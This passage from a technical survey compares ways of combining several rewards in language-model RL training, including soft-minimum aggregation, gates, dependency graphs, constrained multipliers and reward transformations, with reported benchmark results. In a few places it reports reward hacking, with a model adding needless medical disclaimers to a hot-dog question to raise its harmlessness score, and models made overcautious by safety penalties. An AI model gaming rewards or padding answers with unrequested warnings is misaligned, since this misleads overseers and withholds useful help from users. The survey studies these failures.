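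The paper points out that RVPO and the explicit penalty were the only multi-reward methods whose last checkpoint was also their best. This is weak evidence of stability, because with six checkpoints a method has a one-in-six chance of peaking at the last one even if all the differences between checkpoints are noise. The RVPO run also raised k from 1 to 2, the schedule that had ended at zero on medical questions. This is another reason to doubt that the sweep found a generally good setting.

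### Trials by other researchers

There is no known independent replication of Apple's RVPO trials. The closest is the drug-design experiment by Gao and colleagues, where replacing GDPO's mean with a soft minimum had a much larger effect than any in the Apple trials. Compensation may matter more in drug design because numerical predictors, rather than a lenient language-model judge, score the molecules, and improving one property of a molecule often damages another.

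Later papers on combining rewards have mostly used GDPO for comparison. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each channel's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the channel's average raw reward as a fraction of its possible range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\gamma = 1$, a format channel averaging 0.95 gets a factor of 0.05, while a correctness channel averaging 0.4 gets 0.6, twelve times as much. Unlike RVPO, this rule can identify the lagging channel, because it uses the raw averages that standardising removes. It scored higher than GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with one run per configuration. That fits the idea that an equal-weight mean gives easy channels too much weight, but the paper doesn't compare the rule with RVPO.

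Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, cite RVPO but don't test it either. They keep GDPO's standardised rewards but change which parts of the response each one affects, a problem RVPO doesn't address. They find the relevant parts by feeding the response back through the model with and without the information behind one reward, such as a database error message, and seeing where the model's predictions change. A format penalty then falls mainly on the malformed tags instead of the whole answer.

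Their instruction-following experiment would be a good place to test a variance penalty. Each prompt has 5 to 13 constraints, and a program checks every one, so a lenient judge can't distort the results. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 58.3% across several benchmarks before training, 61.1% with GRPO, 61.4% with GDPO and 62.5% with their own method. Comparing how often each constraint fails under a mean and under a soft minimum would show directly whether the soft minimum reduces neglect.

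*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) suggests that there may not always be much neglect to fix. Before training, the model satisfied every constraint in 57.3% of cases on MulDimIF, a benchmark of instructions with several constraints. After training with GDPO, it did so in 88.6%, averaged over three runs. On the hardest level, the figure rose from 32.3% to 84.1%. GRPO-Rate, whose name suggests a reward for the share of constraints met, reached 89.1% overall, and GRPO-All, whose name suggests a reward only for meeting all of them, reached 88.3%. The best method tested, which ranks responses without adding their scores, reached 90.1%.

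## Gates, thresholds and other ways to limit compensation

The soft minimum treats all channels alike, even when one is a requirement and the others are only desirable. In other methods, the designer names the required channel and usually sets a score that counts as good enough. When the model falls short, the method withholds other rewards, raises the required channel's weight or reshapes its score.

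### Withholding reward until a response meets a requirement

In the earlier word-limit example, an over-long answer with a total of 2 beat the best answer within the limit, which scored 1.8. If the designer turns the limit into a *gate*, the long answer gets 0 no matter how much detail it adds, and the short one keeps its 1.8.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train models that answer questions about images. Their rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional, and the reward for a response is

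$$r=m_{\text{content}}\;m_{\text{format}}\sum_k w_k s_k ,$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is its weight. The format mask $m_{\text{format}}$ is 0 if the response repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. The content mask $m_{\text{content}}$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise both masks are 1. Additional criteria therefore earn nothing until the response meets the essential ones.

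Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks before training. After training on each of three public datasets, with eight responses per prompt, it averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with a reward for the final answer alone, and 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the rubric method. Besides adding the gate, the rubric method scores intermediate steps and rescales the scores, so we can't credit the gate with the gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points.

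The rescaling also makes the gate depend partly on how the rest of the group scores. Before applying the mask, Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores across the group to separate responses that score almost the same. If the whole group lies below a threshold, the stretched scores run from 0 to 0.5, and if the whole group lies above it, they run from 0.5 to 1. This stops a uniformly bad group from earning full credit. But if the threshold is 0.5 and three responses score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the only essential criterion, the 0.4 becomes 0.5, which counts as partly met, and that response passes the gate. Conversely, a response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria gets nothing if the rest of the group scores 1 on both, because both of its scores become 0.5. Neither problem arises with pass-or-fail criteria.

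Liu and colleagues tried a milder gate in their GDPO experiments. Their *conditioned reward* pays for an easy channel $k$ only when the response does well enough on a harder channel $l$:

$$\tilde r_k=\mathbf{1}[r_l\ge t]\;r_k .$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[r_l\ge t]$ is 1 when the harder channel reaches the pass mark $t$ and 0 otherwise. The harder channel's own reward still counts. In a group of four answers, one for each combination of right or wrong and short or long, plain GDPO gives the right but long answer the same advantage as the wrong but short one. If shortness counts only for right answers, the right but long answer has an advantage of 0.37 before batch normalisation, and the wrong but short one has −1.37.

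The table shows the effect on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Over the length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the conditioned reward, GDPO beat the untrained model's accuracy and kept most of the cut in length, but it produced far more over-long answers than plain GDPO. The increase was much smaller on easier problems. On MATH, for example, the share of over-long answers rose from 0.1% to 1.4%. This makes sense because the conditioned reward doesn't favour short answers when every answer in a group is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems. Accuracy on the four other tests changed by between −0.4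 and +1.9 points.

The gate also made the weights more useful. With the gate, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers, whereas moderate cuts to the weight had hardly any effect without it.

### When too few responses pass

If each response passes a gate with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Under a full gate like that of Yu and colleagues, every response in such a group gets zero reward, so the group gives no training signal.

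| Pass rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

At a pass rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight are wasted. If the model meets each of five independent essential criteria 55% of the time, it meets all five about 5% of the time, so a pass rate this low doesn't require one very hard criterion.

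In groups where every response fails the requirement, a plain sum wouldn't teach it either. But a gate also stops the model from learning about the other channels, some of which might have helped it towards a pass. This hardly matters when passes are common. On MulDimIF, for example, an apparently all-or-nothing reward did almost as well as a reward for the share of constraints met.

Yu and colleagues had the opposite problem of prompts that were too easy. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the untrained model and kept only prompts where at least one response got no credit on an essential criterion. The untrained model's average rubric score on these prompts was between 0.31 and 0.42, so passes probably weren't rare overall, although some prompts could still have had none.

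A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If 5% of responses truly pass and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the rest, almost half of the responses that get through the gate are failures. When one of these failures is the only response to pass in its group of eight, its GRPO advantage is about 2.5, however bad it is. The soft minimum gives an isolated false pass a much smaller advantage.

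Errors accumulate when several verdicts must all be right. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but it got every criterion right on only 87.3% of responses. Its false-pass rate was 11.5% on responses that never gave a final answer and 18.0% on responses written to trick it. Where possible, the judge only extracts the relevant value from a response, and a program compares it with the correct one. When the judge decided instead, the two rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%. This favours gates on properties that a program can check, such as output format.

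### Partial gates between related criteria

Some criteria should count fully only if the response also meets another. For example, using evidence well should earn less if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these relations as a graph with arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. A language model builds the graph once for each rubric, and training reuses it for every response to that prompt.

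Their method, GEAR, starts from the judge's score $p_i$ for each criterion and reduces it when a condition isn't met:

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr),\qquad
r=\frac{\sum_i w_i\hat q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}.$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of conditions for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the fraction of that criterion's score that remains if condition $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. If the facts score 0.3 and the use of evidence scores 0.9, treating the facts as a strong prerequisite reduces the evidence score to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. A plain sum would leave it at 0.9, and a hard gate that required 0.5 for the facts would cut it to 0.

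Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and changed only the aggregation. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three runs per method.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

This is a cleaner test of gates than the one with images, and the hard gates did worse than no gates. But the gates seem to have been unusually severe. Where the judge gave both a criterion and its prerequisite at least 0.5, the gates kept only 19% of the criterion's credit on average. A gate that checked only that prerequisite, with a pass mark of 0.5, would have kept all of it, so something else must have blocked the credit, perhaps another prerequisite or a stricter pass mark. The result is a reason to be wary of strict gates on noisy verdicts, but it doesn't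 show that one reliable gate would do harm, and ProRubric's all-or-nothing dimensions did better than a sum.

GEAR kept only 27% of the credit in those cases. In a separate set of 300 cases labelled by people, it kept 65%, compared with 23% for the hard gates. GEAR removed most of the credit given to criteria whose prerequisites were not met, reducing the average from 0.082 under the sum to 0.010.

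Only part of the gain comes from the formula. When Lv and colleagues told the judge about the relations by writing the conditions into the wording of each criterion, and kept the plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. This was just over half of the improvement from GEAR, which averaged 73.3. The relations do have to be sensible. With the arrows randomly rearranged, the Qwen model scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, slightly below the 56.7 for the sum and well below GEAR's 62.9.

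GEAR's main weakness as a remedy for constraint neglect is that it still adds the adjusted scores, so a response can fail a required criterion that no other criterion depends on and make up the loss on other criteria. The graph can also be wrong. Two annotators checked 180 arrows and found 91.7% valid, but their check didn't cover missing arrows. Because a failed condition can only reduce credit, GEAR also can't express a rule such as "either of these two will do".

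### Constraints with a minimum score

Another approach keeps the sum but adjusts the weight of the required channel until the model does well enough on it. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study the standard form. With $R_s$ for the reward to maximise, $R_h$ for the required one and $b$ for its minimum, the problem is

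$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R_s]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}[R_h]\ge b .$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Training replaces the constraint with a *multiplier* $\lambda$, which is never negative, and alternates between two steps:

1. Update the model to increase $R_s+\lambda(R_h-b)$, minus the drift penalty.
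2. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\{0,\ \lambda-\alpha(\mathbb{E}[R_h]-b)\}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

For example, suppose the minimum pass rate is 95% and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the model passes 80% of the time, $\lambda$ rises by 0.075. If the pass rate later reaches 97%, $\lambda$ falls by 0.01. AMRP also changes its weights during training, but it has no stated minimum.

Safe RLHF, published in 2023, applied this idea to language models. Li and colleagues describe it as maximising a helpfulness reward while keeping the expected safety cost below a set limit. They object that its updates can be unstable because the multiplier keeps rising until the model meets the limit. If the multiplier is too high by then, the model becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls and violations return.

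They illustrate this with a simple game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. If both take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which is growth of about 12% per step when $\alpha=0.5$. The average over all the steps can still be close to the solution, but developers normally deploy the last version of a model, not the average.

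In their language-model experiment, the *optimistic* method updates the logarithm of the multiplier with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$, a prediction of the next gradient, instead of the current gradient $g_t$. If the shortfall has just shrunk from 0.15 to 0.10, the update uses 0.05, so the multiplier slows down before it overshoots. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the best one when training can choose any probabilities for the responses. For neural networks, they prove only that it converges to somewhere near the best one. Both proofs assume that some policy can meet every minimum with room to spare, because otherwise the multiplier has no level at which to settle.

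Li and colleagues tested the optimistic method on Alpaca-7B with the helpfulness and safety models released for Safe RLHF. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. In their plots, the optimistic method ended training within the safety limit with a competitive helpfulness reward, while the standard method's safety got worse. On new prompts, the optimistic method scored higher on both measures. This shows that it can cope with large step sizes, but not that it is better than a well-tuned standard method. The same two models supplied the training rewards and the evaluation scores, so the test also doesn't show whether people would find the responses safer.

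### Requirements on the average and on every response

Because the constraint covers only the average of $R_h$, the optimal policy may still give unsafe answers regularly. Li and colleagues give a small example with two possible answers, which earn helpfulness rewards of 1 and 0. On the shifted safety scale, where the average must be at least 0, the helpful answer scores −0.7 and the other scores 0.3. A policy therefore satisfies the constraint if it gives the unsafe answer at most 30% of the time, and the optimal policy gives it exactly 30% of the time.

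At that optimum, the multiplier is 1. The unsafe answer then has a combined reward of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the safe one has 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. So a high helpfulness score still makes up for an unsafe answer, and the multiplier only sets how much helpfulness is needed. This is fine for a requirement on an average, such as the average cost of running the model, but not for something that no answer should do.

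A minimum pass rate of 95% likewise allows one failure in twenty. Someone who asks twenty questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer, if failures are independent. Failures may also cluster on certain prompts. A model that always passes on 90% of prompts and passes half the time on the other 10% meets the same target. Graded scores allow even more compensation between responses, because nine answers each one point above the minimum can offset an answer nine points below it. Counting violations instead of averaging scores prevents this offsetting.

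Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, set a stricter target. Their method from Meta, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), requires

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{the response satisfies every constraint}\bigr)\ge 1 .$$

CGPO works more like a gate than like Safe RLHF, even though its name suggests a constraint method. It has no multiplier. Rule-based and language-model judges check each response, and a single violation puts it in the negative group. Training then makes responses in the positive group more likely, especially those with high rewards. Two of the three versions also make low-reward responses in the negative group less likely.

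Xu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five kinds of task, including safety. CGPO beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2 (general chat), 12.5% on Arena-Hard (difficult questions) and 5% on HumanEval (programming). PPO's programming scores fell sharply late in training, but CGPO's didn't. One version of CGPO also refused harmless requests least often. But CGPO gives each kind of task its own reward model, judges and settings, so the improvement may come from this separation as much as from the constraints.

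A target of 100% doesn't guarantee that the trained model never fails, because CGPO, like any gate, acts on the responses sampled during training and relies on imperfect judges. The advantage of a per-response rule is that good answers elsewhere can't offset a bad one.

### Reshaping scores around a threshold

The designer can also change the scores before adding them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, whose doubled penalty for harmful answers came up earlier, take their formula from economic models of how much people value additional consumption. The *Inada conditions* in economics say, roughly, that more is always better, that each extra unit matters less than the last, and that the first units matter enormously. For a reward $r$ with threshold $\tau$, their transformation is

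$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r>\tau,\\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

When $\gamma=1$, the upper line becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. Above the threshold, $\gamma$ sets how quickly further gains lose value. Below it, $\beta$ (unrelated to the drift penalty) sets the penalty for each point. The lower line is straight, so the penalty doesn't grow steeper as the score gets worse, although the Inada conditions might suggest that it should.

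How much compensation remains depends on which channels the designer transforms. Suppose $\tau=0$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, and a response scores −3 on harmlessness, which becomes −6. If helpfulness is not transformed, 6 points of it offset the harm, compared with 3 in a plain sum. If helpfulness is transformed too, offsetting the harm takes about 402 points, because $\ln(403)\approx 6$. With $\gamma$ above 1, each transformed channel can contribute at most $1/(\gamma-1)$, so compensation has a ceiling, as it does under the soft minimum. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only harmlessness, so they didn't test these stricter versions.

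They tested what happens without each part of the transformation. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each model to one trained on the plain sum, excluding ties.

| Transformation of harmlessness | Harmlessness wins (%) | Helpfulness wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full (β = 2, γ = 1) | 75 | 52 |
| No extra penalty below the threshold (β = 1, γ = 1) | 88 | 7 |
| No flattening above the threshold (β = 2, γ = 0) | 65 | 60 |

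The last row does nearly as well as the first on average, so most of the benefit may come from the heavier penalty. The middle row is harder to explain because, without the extra penalty, the model mostly dodged questions and tied with the baseline in 82% of harmlessness comparisons, yet a smaller penalty for harm should give it less reason to dodge. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain this.

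When asked about hot dog toppings, the baseline model added that it wasn't a doctor and couldn't replace medical advice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as reward hacking, because the disclaimers raise the harmlessness score. Flattening the reward above the threshold reduces the gain from adding them, but it doesn't correct the faulty score.

The main difficulty is choosing $\tau$. A reward model trained only on comparisons between responses learns differences between scores, so its zero has no particular meaning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the threshold and the other two constants by trying several values on validation data, and call for better ways to choose thresholds. The same problem affects the minimum $b$ in a constrained method.

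The transformation does little for a checklist, because a pass-or-fail channel has only two scores, and changing the distance between them is the same as changing the channel's weight. GDPO and RVPO would then remove that change when they standardise the channel.

### What the soft minimum leaves to the group

The next table compares these methods with RVPO's soft minimum.

| Method | What the designer sets | Where the requirement applies | Compensation that remains |
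|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate | Essential criteria and a pass mark | Each response | None for a failed essential criterion |
| Conditioned reward | Which rewards depend on which, and a pass mark | Each response | From rewards outside the condition |
| GEAR | A graph of conditions and how much credit survives | Each response | Full, between unrelated criteria |
| Multiplier | A minimum average and a step size | The average over responses and prompts | Full, at a price set by the multiplier |
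| Transformed reward | A threshold, a penalty and a curvature | Each response | At a worse rate, or up to a ceiling |
| Soft minimum | The risk coefficient k | Each response, relative to its group | Up to ln(M)/k above the lowest channel |

The soft minimum asks the least of the designer. Montero and colleagues point out that constrained methods need explicit thresholds, and RVPO doesn't. It does need a value for k, and the advice on choosing one is tentative. The October version of their paper suggests setting k to

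$$k^*=\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\min_j Z_j|\,\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the inter-objective variance. At this value, the approximate variance penalty is as large, on average, as the lowest channel's distance from zero. In their rubric runs the formula gave about 4.4, more than twice the value at which their main medical schedule ends. They present it as a rough guide to scale and haven't validated it separately.

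Montero and colleagues leave a comparison with constrained methods to future work, but Li and colleagues' example with two answers suggests a possible result. If helpfulness and safety are treated as pass-or-fail channels, one answer is helpful but unsafe and the other is safe but unhelpful. In a large group, each answer's two standardised rewards are then equal and opposite, so GDPO's mean is zero for both answers.

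If 30% of the responses are unsafe, the soft minimum with k = 1 gives −0.88 to the unsafe answer and −0.20 to the safe one, so training makes unsafe answers rarer. If 70% are unsafe, the two values swap and training makes unsafe answers more common. The more common answer gets the higher value because the rarer answer's scores on the objectives lie further apart. A constraint would move the share of unsafe answers towards the 30% limit from either starting point. A safety gate that also rewards safe answers would push that share towards zero, provided the model sometimes gives a safe answer.
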